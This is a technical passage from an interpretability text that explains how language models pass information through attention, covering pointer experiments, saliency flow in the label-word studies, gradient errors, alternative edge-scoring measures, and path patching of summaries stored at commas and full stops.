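Steering also requires the summary position to hold information about where to look. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) call this information a pointer in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. The pointer forms a query that matches an "address" at an earlier token, and attention then fetches the "payload", the content stored beside that address.

Prakash and colleagues ran an experiment on Llama-3-70B-Instruct in which a pointer and a payload should produce different answers. In each story, two characters fill containers with drinks, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. In one example, the right answer is "coffee" and the other drink is "beer". A counterfactual story reverses the order of the characters and changes the drinks, making the right answer "tea". Prakash and colleagues took the vector at the counterfactual's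 final colon and inserted it into the original run. A payload should produce "tea", while a pointer should direct the model to the other place in the original story and produce "beer".

Across 80 pairs of stories, patching layers 34 to 52 made the answer follow the pointer, while patching beyond layer 56 made it follow the payload. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the answer "beer", since neither undisturbed run gives it. This method could not have revealed a pointer in the film-review prompts, because "dull" and "great" appear in the same position.

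Gandikota and colleagues found that a comma in Qwen3-VL-8B's output stores a pointer to a place in the image, not the letter written before it. They asked the model to list the letters in all panels that contain a given shape. When they blocked the last comma from attending to the letter just written, the model wrote that letter again in 67.8% of cases. This result alone could also suggest that the comma stores the letter.

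To show this, they took the comma's vector from a run that had listed panels 2 and 4, and inserted it at the colon of a prompt whose matching panels were 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the comma stored a count of two answers, the model would continue with panel 3. If it stored the set of finished panels, the model would start with panel 1. If it stored "done up to panel 4", the model would go to panel 6, which it did in 98.4% of cases with the vector from layer 20.

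Gandikota and colleagues also tested how a pointer acts in the single-answer task. They inserted a different pointer at the shape word and held the original queries fixed in the 32 heads that read the image. The model kept its original answer in 98.4% of cases. When they instead held the queries fixed in 32 random heads, the new pointer took effect in 86.5% of cases.

But the pointer reaches the colon through values. Replacing only the values that 16 earlier heads read redirected the answer in 87.5% of cases. An effect through one head's values therefore doesn't prove that the answer itself passed through them. To rule out a pointer, an experimenter also has to freeze attention in the later layers, where the pointer would be used.

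### Information in the attention pattern

Attention weights can also convey content that no value vector carries. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to generate inputs whose activations nearly match a given activation. The activation encodes what those inputs have in common. They applied this method to a two-layer transformer that adds three-digit numbers with 98% accuracy.

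In one sum, a first-layer head at the equals sign put almost all its attention on an 8, the tens digit of one number. Its lack of attention to the other number's tens digit meant that its output also carried information about that digit. In the inputs that gave nearly the same output, the other digit was always at least 4, enough to guarantee a carry. When Huang and colleagues constructed sums with a smaller digit there, the head distributed its attention differently and its output changed greatly.

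A knockout would miss this because blocking an edge with almost no weight changes almost nothing, so the other digit would appear irrelevant. Although no value vector carried the information to the equals sign, the head's output there includes it, and later layers can read it.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Anthropic for explaining why a head attends where it does. The team's earlier attribution graphs, which map how features inside a model influence one another, treated attention weights as fixed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph showed that the name came from the first "Sally", but not why the model attended to it.

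QK attributions fill this gap by splitting the raw attention score. Sparse autoencoders, networks that express a vector as a sum of a few interpretable features, give approximately $x_i = \sum_m a_m f_m$ at the query position and $x_j = \sum_n b_n g_n$ at the key position. The score before the softmax is then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\, f_m^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, g_n \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

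Each term in the attention score gives the contribution of a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. Kamath and colleagues combine these terms with "head loadings", which measure how much of one feature's influence on another passes through each head.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only from the attention scores of a selected 3 to 10% of heads. The values still carried "Sally", but the model stopped repeating it and predicted common names for aunts instead.

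Another case resembles the missing digit. When the model is asked in one prompt whether a banana is yellow and in another whether it is red, it moves broadly similar features from "banana" to the colour word, but through different attention heads. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another does when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

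QK attributions explain the raw attention scores, but the final weights also depend on how positions compete in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for that competition by hand, and the error terms can hide part of the explanation. In the film review, the method could show whether features from the comma help form the query that makes "was" attend to "dull".

### Tests for a claim of storage

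If blocking edges into the comma hurts the answer, four further tests can show whether the comma stores the verdict:

- **Freeze attention during the knockout.** Hold all other attention weights at their original values, at every later position and in every later layer. Any remaining damage cannot come from redirected attention.
- **Cut off the source after the comma.** Let the comma read "dull" but block all later positions from doing so. The model should still prefer "bad", and more strongly than when a placeholder replaces "dull", which measures guessing. Masking and zeroing should both give this result.
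- **Separate pointer from content.** Swap the comma's vector between prompts that differ in both the content and its place, so that a stored verdict and a stored pointer lead to different answers.
- **Freeze attention during the swap.** Tigges and colleagues took this precaution in their comma experiments. If the answer still follows the inserted vector, the model is using content from the comma and not just directions to look elsewhere.

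## Saliency flow and the label-word experiments

A knockout needs a fresh run of the model for every set of edges it tests. A prompt of 188 tokens contains 17,578 pairs of a later and an earlier token. Testing each pair separately in each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers would take about 844,000 runs, even with all heads in a layer blocked together. Saliency flow estimates all these effects from one forward and one backward pass. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, used it to argue that models collect information about the examples in a prompt at the words that label them. (This is not the group that studied "Mary" and "John".)

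### A first-order estimate of removing an edge

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss, here the negative log-probability of the right answer. The backward pass computes how fast the loss changes with each attention weight. If the loss were a linear function of the weight $A_{ij}$, setting that weight to zero would change it by

$$\mathcal{L}(A_{ij}=0) - \mathcal{L} \approx -A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

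Wang and colleagues add up this product over the heads $h$ of layer $l$ and drop the sign:

$$I_l(i,j) = \left|\,\sum_h A^{h,l}_{ij}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A^{h,l}_{ij}}\,\right|$$

The derivative can be written out. A head adds $A_{ij} W_O v_j$ to the stream at position $i$, so with $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's attention output there,

$$I_l(i,j) = \left|\, g_i^{\top} \sum_h A^{h,l}_{ij}\, W_O^{h,l} v_j^{h,l} \,\right|$$

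The sum is everything position $i$ receives from position $j$ in this layer, and $g_i$ picks out the part that affects the loss. The gradient passes back through all later layers, so the score estimates a total effect.

Saliency flow estimates the effect of zeroing an attention weight after the softmax, which can be completely different from the effect of masking it before the softmax. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that puts half its weight on each of two tokens with the same value. Masking either token leaves the head's output unchanged, while zeroing either weight halves it. Saliency flow rates both edges as important, but the gradient with respect to their pre-softmax scores would be zero.

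Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, so an edge that helps the right answer gets the same score as one that hurts it by the same amount.

### Three averages

Wang and colleagues studied in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Each example, or demonstration, is a text and its label, such as a film review followed by "Positive". In the terms used so far, the demonstration text is the source, the label word is the suspected summary position, and the last token of the prompt is the output position.

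For each layer, they average the saliency scores over three sets of edges:

- $S_{wp}$ covers the edges by which label words read earlier tokens.
- $S_{pq}$ covers the edges by which the output position reads label words.
- $S_{ww}$ covers all other edges between different tokens.

Take a made-up prompt of five tokens, "dull bad superb good lovely". The labels are "bad" and "good", and the model has to label "lovely", which is also the output position. Suppose that a layer has one head with these attention weights (each row shows what one token reads):

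| | "dull" | "bad" | "superb" | "good" | "lovely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 1.0 | | | | |
| "bad" | 0.6 | 0.4 | | | |
| "superb" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | | |
| "good" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| "lovely" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Multiplying each weight by an equally invented gradient (its size only) gives the scores:

| Average | Weight × gradient for each edge | Total | Edges | Mean |
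|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_{wp}$ | "bad" reads "dull": 0.6 × 0.5<br>"good" reads "dull": 0.1 × 0.2<br>"good" reads "bad": 0.2 × 0.1<br>"good" reads "superb": 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.64 | 4 | 0.16 |
| $S_{pq}$ | "lovely" reads "bad": 0.3 × 0.2<br>"lovely" reads "good": 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.26 | 2 | 0.13 |
| $S_{ww}$ | "superb" reads "dull": 0.5 × 0.1<br>"superb" reads "bad": 0.2 × 0.1<br>"lovely" reads "dull": 0.1 × 0.2<br>"lovely" reads "superb": 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.03 |

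The edge from "good" back to "bad" counts as text-to-label flow because the definition includes every token before a label word. The two label averages are close, although the first set of edges has a total 2.5 times that of the second.

### The label-word study

Wang and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments mainly on GPT2-XL and checked most of them on the larger GPT-J. They used four datasets, for classifying film reviews by sentiment (two labels), questions by type (six), news articles by topic (four) and dialogues by emotion (four). They sampled 1,000 test inputs, gave the model one demonstration per label, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

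In the early layers of GPT2-XL, the text-to-label average was high and the label-to-output average was low. In the later layers, the label-to-output average dominated. Both usually exceeded the average for all other edges. Wang and colleagues concluded that label words gather information from the demonstrations in shallow layers, and that the model extracts that information in deep layers to form its answer.

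They tested the first half of this claim with a knockout, setting to zero all the attention weights from label words to earlier tokens in either the first or the last five layers. They measured how often the model still chose the same label, and how much its five most likely next words overlapped with the original five. Isolating the label words had a marked effect in the first five layers and almost none in the last five. Isolating randomly chosen other words had little effect in either place. This control matters because isolating a token also cuts it off from the first token of the prompt, which can be disruptive by itself.

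In one news example, the isolated model still answered "World", but its other likely words changed from "Technology" and "Politics" to "The", "Google" and a line break. Counting only changed labels would have missed this.

The second half of the claim rests mainly on a correlation. Wang and colleagues used the attention from the output position to each label word, summed over the heads of a layer, to predict which label the model would choose. They scored the predictions by AUC-ROC, the chance that a label the model chose has more attention than one it did not. The deep layers of both models came close to 0.8, where a useless predictor would score 0.5.

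Attention to "good" could therefore correlate with the answer "good" without causing it. An earlier layer might determine the answer, and later heads might then attend to the matching word. Wang and colleagues also report each layer's cumulative share of the AUC-ROC above 0.5 as its contribution to the prediction, but this measure is also correlational.

Two applications in the paper come closer to a causal test. One multiplies the attention to each label word by a learned factor, which raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%. Attention to the labels can therefore change the answer, but the factors were learned from extra examples, so the result is weak evidence of how the unmodified model decides.

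The other application deletes the demonstrations and keeps only the stored vectors of the label words and of formatting words such as "Sentiment:". GPT-J then gave its original answer in 89% of cases, compared with 53% when it received the same words as plain text. The stored vectors must therefore contain information from the deleted text. Some of it could be in the formatting vectors, since "Sentiment:" also comes after the review. Keeping the formatting vectors but replacing the label words with random words preserved only 49% of answers. However, this control also removes the names of the labels, so it does not show whether the information was in the label-word vectors or the formatting vectors.

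GPT2-XL also performed poorly on these tasks, with an accuracy of 61% on the reviews, where guessing gives about 50%, and 15% on the emotions. The experiments therefore trace how the model reached its answers, many of which were wrong. Reassuringly, the isolation test and the correlation gave similar results on LLaMA-33B, which classified 83% of reviews correctly with "A" and "B" as labels and eight demonstrations per label.

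### Class as the key, label as the value

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, have since tested the reading step by intervention, patching activations between prompts that differed in only one respect. They used Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, mostly with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar".

Exchanging the two labels throughout a prompt flipped Qwen3-4B's answer. Inserting only the label tokens' values from the exchanged prompt, in layers 21 to 29, reproduced 86% of that effect. With the labels unchanged, replacing one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the log-probability of the right label, relative to the wrong one, by 2.87. Inserting only the label tokens' keys from the changed prompt, in the same layers, lowered it by 2.35. Using a different sentence of the same class changed it by only 0.08.

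The label token collects the class of the sentence before it, and later heads use that class as a key to select which label word to attend to. They then copy the label's own identity from that word, not the class. In the terms Prakash and colleagues use for pointers, the class is an address and the label is the payload. Blocking the text-to-label edges therefore hurts performance because the heads can no longer find the right label for the output position.

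About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 write the class, and about ninety heads in the upper layers read it. Roughly 60% of the effect of changing the class passes through these reading heads. This provides the causal support that the 2023 claim about reading lacked.

The writing layers fit less well. In Qwen3-4B they begin about a quarter of the way up, whereas the isolation test found its large effect in the first tenth of GPT2-XL. Writing may start earlier in the older models, or early isolation may damage something later writing depends on, such as the label token's information about its position in the prompt. The isolation test can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares only the first and last five layers and leaves out the middle.

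The mechanism may also differ between the two studies. In Gao and Gao's models, the reading heads attend mostly to the start of the prompt unless some label has occurred at least twice. Wang and colleagues' main 2023 experiments showed each label once, though they got similar results with two demonstrations per label. They also used meaningful words as labels, and Gao and Gao found that, for such labels, part of the preference follows the words' meaning and lies outside this circuit.

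### What depth and edge counts build in

Part of the 2023 pattern would appear in any transformer. After the last layer's attention writes information into a label word, no attention layer remains to carry it to the output position. The gradient there is exactly zero, so $S_{wp}$ is too. One layer earlier, only one attention layer remains to carry the information onward. The text-to-label average therefore has to fall to zero by the last layer, but the architecture does not determine where the fall begins.

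The same argument weakens the isolation test in the last five layers. Isolating label words in the final layer cannot change the answer, and anything written to them in the other four can reach the answer only through the few layers above, so the lack of an effect was largely predictable. Isolating other words in the first five layers did little harm, so the effect of isolating label words there was not predictable. Sliding a window of five layers through the whole model would have made a better test.

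The averages do not reflect how many edges each set contains. In the news dataset, the four demonstrations take up 151 tokens and the article to be classified another 37. If the labels are evenly spaced, each layer has about 370 text-to-label edges, 4 label-to-output edges and about 17,200 others. The total flow over the other edges exceeds the flow from labels to output unless the average label-to-output edge scores about 4,300 times as high as the average edge among the others.

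This also distorts the comparison with $S_{ww}$. In the last layer, only edges into the output position can have a score above zero. Four of these come from label words. The other 183 belong to the $S_{ww}$ set, where their scores are averaged over all 17,200 edges. Even if every edge into the output position had the same score, the label-to-output average would be about 94 times $S_{ww}$. A fairer baseline would average only the edges from other words into the output position in the same layer.

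### Where the gradient misleads

A gradient can give a poor estimate of the effect of removing an edge, because it describes small changes and removal is often a large one. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studied these errors in attribution patching, which uses the same linear estimate to predict the effect of activation patching. The worst errors often involved heads with saturated attention, where nearly all the weight is already on one token.

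Suppose an attention head splits its weight between two tokens, and one has a raw score 6 higher than the other. That token's weight is then 0.9975. Removing the difference in scores would lower the weight to 0.5, a drop of about 0.5, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a drop of only 0.015, which is more than thirty times too small.

Softmax saturation can hide summaries that later heads use as keys. Saliency flow differentiates with respect to the attention weight, so saturation in the reading head does not suppress the score of the reading edge. But the gradient for the writing edge passes back through that head's softmax. If the head puts nearly all its attention on the right label, the writing edge can get almost no score, even though it determined where the head attends. Kramár and colleagues fix this in attribution patching by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the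 gradient only for the steps after it.

The loss can also saturate. The gradient of the negative log-probability with respect to the right answer's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the answer's probability. When the model gives the right answer a probability of 99%, this gradient is one-fiftieth as large as when it gives 50%. Averages over many prompts will therefore mostly reflect those on which the model was unsure or wrong. Differentiating the logit difference instead of the loss avoids this.

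Most of the error in attribution patching comes from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the curvature of the whole network along a patch was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the patched component, with almost no correlation between the two. Their remedy is to compute the next term of the expansion, which for a single attention weight is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}A_{ij}^2\,\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}^2}$$

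The larger this term is relative to the first-order estimate, the less reliable the estimate is. If the ratio is near 1, even the estimate's sign may be wrong. Zhang and Wang reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B by applying the correction in five small steps. They tested it on patches between prompts, not on saliency flow, but both estimates make the same approximation.

Gradients are still useful for screening. Kramár and colleagues rank components by their gradient estimates, then actually patch the highest-ranked ones. This removes false positives but not false negatives, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical bound on what they may have missed.

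### Other ways to score an edge

Attention weights don't account for the value vectors they multiply, so several measures combine the two, without using the gradient of the loss. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use the length of the vector that token $j$ contributes to token $i$, $\lVert A_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert$, often called value-weighted attention. They applied this measure to BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Separator tokens, commas and full stops received large weights but contributed little, because their value vectors were short where their weights were large.

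Effective attention removes the part of the attention weights that has no effect on a head's output. If two tokens have identical values, the output doesn't depend on how the head divides its weight between them, so weights of 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.3 and 0.3. In general, the method projects each row of the attention matrix onto the combinations of weights for which the weighted values sum to zero, then subtracts that projection from the row. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, found that separators and punctuation in BERT lost much of their prominence under this measure. Effective attention differs little from ordinary attention for short prompts. In the ten-token film review the two would be the same, because ten value vectors with 64 numbers each are usually linearly independent.

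Both measures stop at the attention output, but the MLP that follows can strengthen one token's contribution and weaken another's. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) extended the vector-length method to include the MLP and found these changes in BERT and GPT-2, especially in certain layers.

Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), is an intervention that accounts for the whole layer. It sets one token's value vectors to zero in every head, leaves all attention weights unchanged, and measures the cosine distance between the layer's new and original outputs at another position. The test sentences each had a known cue. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" determines the form of the hidden verb "do". Value Zeroing identified the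 cue better than the competing layer-by-layer measures, and raw attention did worse than random scores.

The researchers then combined the scores across layers and compared them with the effect of blanking out each word. Value Zeroing had the highest rank correlation of any measure, but it was still low, at 0.26 in the pretrained BERT and 0.31 after fine-tuning. The method also keeps the attention weights fixed, so it misses content that acts through keys.

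In the same study, gradients with respect to token vectors gave the cue high scores only in early layers, even though the hidden verb's vector revealed the right number more clearly with depth. The paper concludes that such scores are unreliable for single layers. However, the scores may measure something else. As in the last-layer argument, later changes to the vector at "pictures" no longer matter once the verb's position has read "pictures".

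Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace edges backwards from the output position after a single forward pass. At each point, the stream $y$ is a sum of incoming vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$, and each gets a share of the importance in proportion to

$$\max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\ 0\right)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The algorithm keeps the edges above a threshold and repeats the step at their other ends. On the "Mary" and "John" task, it took 5 seconds for 50 prompts, against 8 minutes for a search by patching, and it recovered largely the same heads along with some that are active in any text.

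Closeness to the sum measures a vector's size, which can differ from its relevance to the answer. If the incoming vectors are (10, 0) and (0, 1), then $y$ is (10, 1). If the answer depends only on the second coordinate of $y$, the first vector gets 91% of the importance but contributes nothing to the answer.

Ferrando and Voita's method, information flow routes, makes no interventions, so self-repair does not affect it, as they point out. For the same reason, it cannot show what the model would do without an edge. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate components, classes it as non-causal. Edin and colleagues report scores on this benchmark for how well the parts each method selects reproduce the model's behaviour. Information flow routes averaged 0.40, against 0.27 for a random selection and 1.56 for a leading gradient method. On the "Mary" and "John" task in Llama-3.1, they scored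 0.09, below random selection.

| Measure | What it scores | Depends on the answer? | Intervenes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | How much $i$ attends to $j$ | No | No |
| Value-weighted attention | Length of the vector that $i$ receives from $j$ | No | No |
| Effective attention | The part of the weight that the values do not cancel | No | No |
| Saliency flow | Estimated change in the loss if the edge were zeroed | Yes | No |
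| Value Zeroing | Change in one layer's output at $i$ without the values of $j$ | No | Yes, within one layer |
| Information flow routes | Closeness of each incoming vector to the sum | Only in where the trace starts | No |
| Attention knockout | Change in the answer | Yes | Yes |

Ferrando and Voita also found a pattern that could mislead a search for summaries at punctuation. In Llama 2-7B, the representation of the first full stop in a text stays almost unchanged through most layers, because attention and MLPs add very little to its residual stream. Later tokens still attend to it, much as they do to the first token of the prompt, so a map of attention weights would make it look like a hub even though little information has been added there.

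## Path patching and summaries at commas

Activation patching can show whether a comma or a full stop holds information that the model later uses. Repeating the patch at every layer shows roughly at which layer that information reaches the token and by which layer attention has moved it to later tokens.

### The recovery curve of one position

Run the "great" version of the film review, but at one position and one layer insert the vector from the "dull" run. The recovery is the share of the gap between the two runs that this single vector closes:

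$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{great}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{dull}} - \text{LD}_{\text{great}}}$$

If the logit difference between "bad" and "good" is 4 on the "dull" prompt and −4 on the "great" prompt, a patch that raises it from −4 to 0.8 has a recovery of 60%. Such results are usually shown as a line plot over the layers, according to *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts interpretability methods for non-experts.

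Imagine a simple model in which the comma reads "dull" in layer 5, while the last "was" reads "dull" in layer 7 and the comma in layer 9. Suppose that the direct route supplies 40% of the effect, the comma supplies 60%, and the two add up. The recovery is then:

| Vector restored just before layer | at "dull" | at the comma | at the last "was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 or 7 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
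| 8 or 9 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| 10 or later | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The curve for "dull" drops after layer 5 because the comma has already read "great" from that position, so restoring "dull" there no longer corrects the comma. The comma's curve rises after the write layer and falls after the read layer. When the curve for "dull" reaches zero, it means only that no later layer uses the content at that position, though the vector there may well still encode the word.

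The two ends of the plot look the same in every model. Before the first layer, the prompts differ only at "dull", so restoring that vector recovers everything, and after the last layer, only the output position matters. Evidence for a summary has to come from the layers in between. In a real model, the curves change gradually, tokens such as "overall" may carry part of the content, and the rows need not add up to 100%. For instance, if either route alone is enough to produce the answer, "dull" and the comma can both show nearly full recovery at the same layer.

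### Corrupting and restoring

The recovery curve comes from restoring, which tests for sufficiency by inserting original activations into a counterfactual run. Corrupting tests for necessity by inserting counterfactual activations into the original run. Heimersheim and Nanda call these methods denoising and noising. The two methods identify different parts of the same chain.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a single neuron activates on the combination and raises the score of "Prize". The counterfactual prompts consist of random words. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the answer, so corrupting components finds the whole circuit. Restoring them one at a time finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel",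 but the other word is still random, so the neuron doesn't activate.

In this example "Peace" is a summary position, and the restoring test misses the head that writes to it. The film review avoids this problem because the comma is the same in both prompts, so restoring what a head writes there can work without a second repair. This is a good reason to choose counterfactuals that differ only at the source.

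The result also depends on the kind of corruption. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, gave GPT-2 small a sentence that ended in a number and a hyphen, as in a range. The model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. When they added random noise to the number that one particular head received, the rate fell to 82.5%. When they gave the head a different number instead, the rate was 88.0%. The head probably helps the model recognise that a number is there, but does not convey which number it is. A researcher who had used only noise could have concluded that it does convey which number.

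### Path patching step by step

Replacing the vector at the comma affects everything that later reads it. Path patching is more selective, because it changes only what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver. Wang and colleagues developed it for their study of "Mary" and "John" in GPT-2 small. It takes four runs:

1. Run the counterfactual prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt and save the activations.
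3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its counterfactual value. Freeze every other attention head at its original output, but let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the receiver's input set to the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and compare the logit difference with that of the undisturbed run.

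Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks any path from the sender to the receiver that runs through a third head. Step 4 unfreezes the heads, so the result includes any response from later layers, such as backup heads taking over.

The receiver can also be the final residual stream. The experiment then measures how a head at the output position affects the logits, excluding effects that pass through other heads. This is slightly broader than the direct effect defined earlier, because it includes effects that pass through the MLPs.

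An attention head has three inputs, and the experimenter can patch each one separately. Leaving out MLPs and layer normalisation, and writing $\Delta h_i$ for the change in the sender's output at position $i$, the patched inputs are

$$q_i = W_Q\,(x_i + \Delta h_i), \qquad k_j = W_K\,(x_j + \Delta h_j), \qquad v_j = W_V\,(x_j + \Delta h_j)$$

The receiving head computes its query at the position where it writes, and its keys and values at the positions it reads. A head that writes into the comma can therefore affect a receiving head at the last "was" through the comma's value or its key. If the comma stores a summary, there should be an effect through the value. An effect through the key means that the comma's content helps attract attention to the comma. The first head can affect the receiving head's query only if another head carries the signal from the comma to "was".

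The "Mary" and "John" circuit has such an intermediate step, and Wang and colleagues found it by working backwards from the answer. They first used the final stream as the receiver and identified three name-copying heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero). They then made the queries of these heads the receiver and found four heads, in layers 7 and 8, that influence them. Finally, they made the values of those four heads the receiver and found heads that write into the second "John". Their counterfactual replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which preserved the grammar but removed the repetition.

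Path patching shows that a signal passes, but not what information it carries. To find out, Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the four middle heads from prompts that changed either the position or the identity of the repeated name. Reversing the position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 in the unpatched model to −0.99, so "John" had the higher logit. Reversing the identity signal lowered it only to 1.77. The information these heads pick up at the second "John" is therefore mainly the position of the first.

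### Testing a set of paths together

Wang and colleagues corrupt one path and leave the rest of the model intact. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend the method to any number of paths. They instead keep the original input on the hypothesized paths and feed the counterfactual input to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

Several paths may share a component, so the method works as if each path had its own copy. A network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ and a residual stream computes $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$. With a separate input for each path, this becomes

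$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Setting only $x_3$ to the counterfactual input tests whether $f_0$ matters through its effect on $f_1$. The score of a hypothesis is

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change when only the named paths keep the original input}}{\text{average change when no path does}}$$

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to check the standard account of induction, the ability to continue a repeated passage. In this account, one head stores at each token information about the token before it. A later head uses this information as keys to find the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and copies it. In a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs, these paths explained only 28.2% of what the induction heads contributed. Several additions to the account raised the figure to 73.5%. One addition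 let the keys carry information from several preceding tokens, so the information stored at each token is apparently a small summary of the recent text.

A high score means the named paths are sufficient, but the list may be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a decision by majority vote among identical voters. Any set that contains a majority explains the outcome perfectly, even if it omits the other voters.

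### A summary at "movie"

Tigges and colleagues used path patching to trace the first summary in GPT-2 small. Their prompts had the form "I thought this movie was dull, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is", with varying adjectives and verbs. They started from the final stream and kept the heads that reduced the logit difference by at least 5% when patched. Four heads met this threshold. Heads 10.4, 9.2 and 10.1 attend mostly to the adjective and the verb, while head 8.5 attends mostly to the second "movie". Head 9.2 also attends partly to the second "movie".

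Tigges and colleagues used heads 8.5 and 9.2 as receivers and found two heads that attend from "movie" back to the adjective and the verb. Patching the output of head 7.1 shifted the logit difference by 7%, and patching that of head 7.5 shifted it by 4%. They found nothing comparable when they ran the same test at other positions.

Ordinary activation patching gives a consistent result. Restoring the residual stream at "movie" mattered in layers 8 and 9, which contain the heads that read from that position, just after the two heads in layer 7 had written to it. The summary is short-lived in this model and carries only a small share of the evidence for or against the film. Most of that evidence evidently reaches the final position by other routes.

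### Commas in a longer story

The evidence for summaries at commas comes from testing Pythia-2.8b on a harder task. In a typical story, Carl hates parties and avoids them, Jack loves parties and joins them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The prompt ends with "Jack feels very", and the metric is the logit difference between "excited" and "nervous". The model has to keep the two people's preferences separate, and Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model in the study that could do this.

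Information about Jack's preference seems to move in three steps. Heads at the comma after "Jack loves parties" collect it. Heads at the repeated "Jack" and at "feels" then attend mainly to that comma, and heads at "very" attend to "Jack" and "feels". Path patching supports the second step. For two heads that write into "Jack" and "feels", corrupting the paths from the commas did more damage than corrupting the paths from the other words in the phrases.

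To compare the commas with the phrases, Tigges and colleagues froze the attention weights and replaced value vectors with those from a story in which the two preferences were exchanged:

| Values replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Phrases and their commas | −75% |
| Phrases, with the commas kept at their original values | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The comma is the same token in both stories, so its values differ only because of information that earlier layers added there. Replacing these values did as much damage as replacing those of the words that state the preference. The two effects add up to the effect of replacing both, which suggests that neither route compensated for the loss of the other in this experiment. What remains after the joint patch may come from later words such as "avoids" and "joins", which express the same preferences.

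Because this counterfactual changes both the word and the attitude, it does not by itself show whether the comma holds a judgement ("likes parties") or something closer to a copy of "loves".

### What freezing attention assumes

Tigges and colleagues froze attention because the model could otherwise stop attending to a patched comma. Freezing also prevents the comma's content from influencing where heads attend, so the method assumes that the content normally has no such influence. That assumption fails for the label tokens that Gao and Gao studied, where an example's class acts through the keys. If a comma's content also affected attention this way, the −37% would not include that effect.

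Freezing attention can also make the comma look more important than it is, because it prevents the model from attending more to the phrase when the value at the comma is odd, as it might otherwise do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the comma stores usable content, but weaker evidence of how much the model would lose without it in normal operation. Running the same patches without freezing attention would show how much freezing changes the result.

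### Longer distances

In a further experiment, the preferences ended in full stops, and Tigges and colleagues added irrelevant text about hats and bicycle rides after each one. They again replaced values and divided the effect of the full stops by the effect of the phrases before them. The ratio was 0.29 with no added text. It rose to 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22, so at the longest distance the full stops had a larger effect than the phrases.

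The added text moves a phrase and its full stop equally far from the end of the prompt, so distance alone does not favour either. The model seems to rely relatively more on punctuation when the relevant passage lies further back. But a ratio can rise because the full stops gain influence or because the phrases lose it, and these figures don't separate the two. Distance also isn't the only factor, since the corresponding ratio in the story with commas is 0.97 (37 divided by 38) without any irrelevant text. The results cover only four distances on one invented task in one model, so they are weak evidence about long documents.

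### Commas in real film reviews

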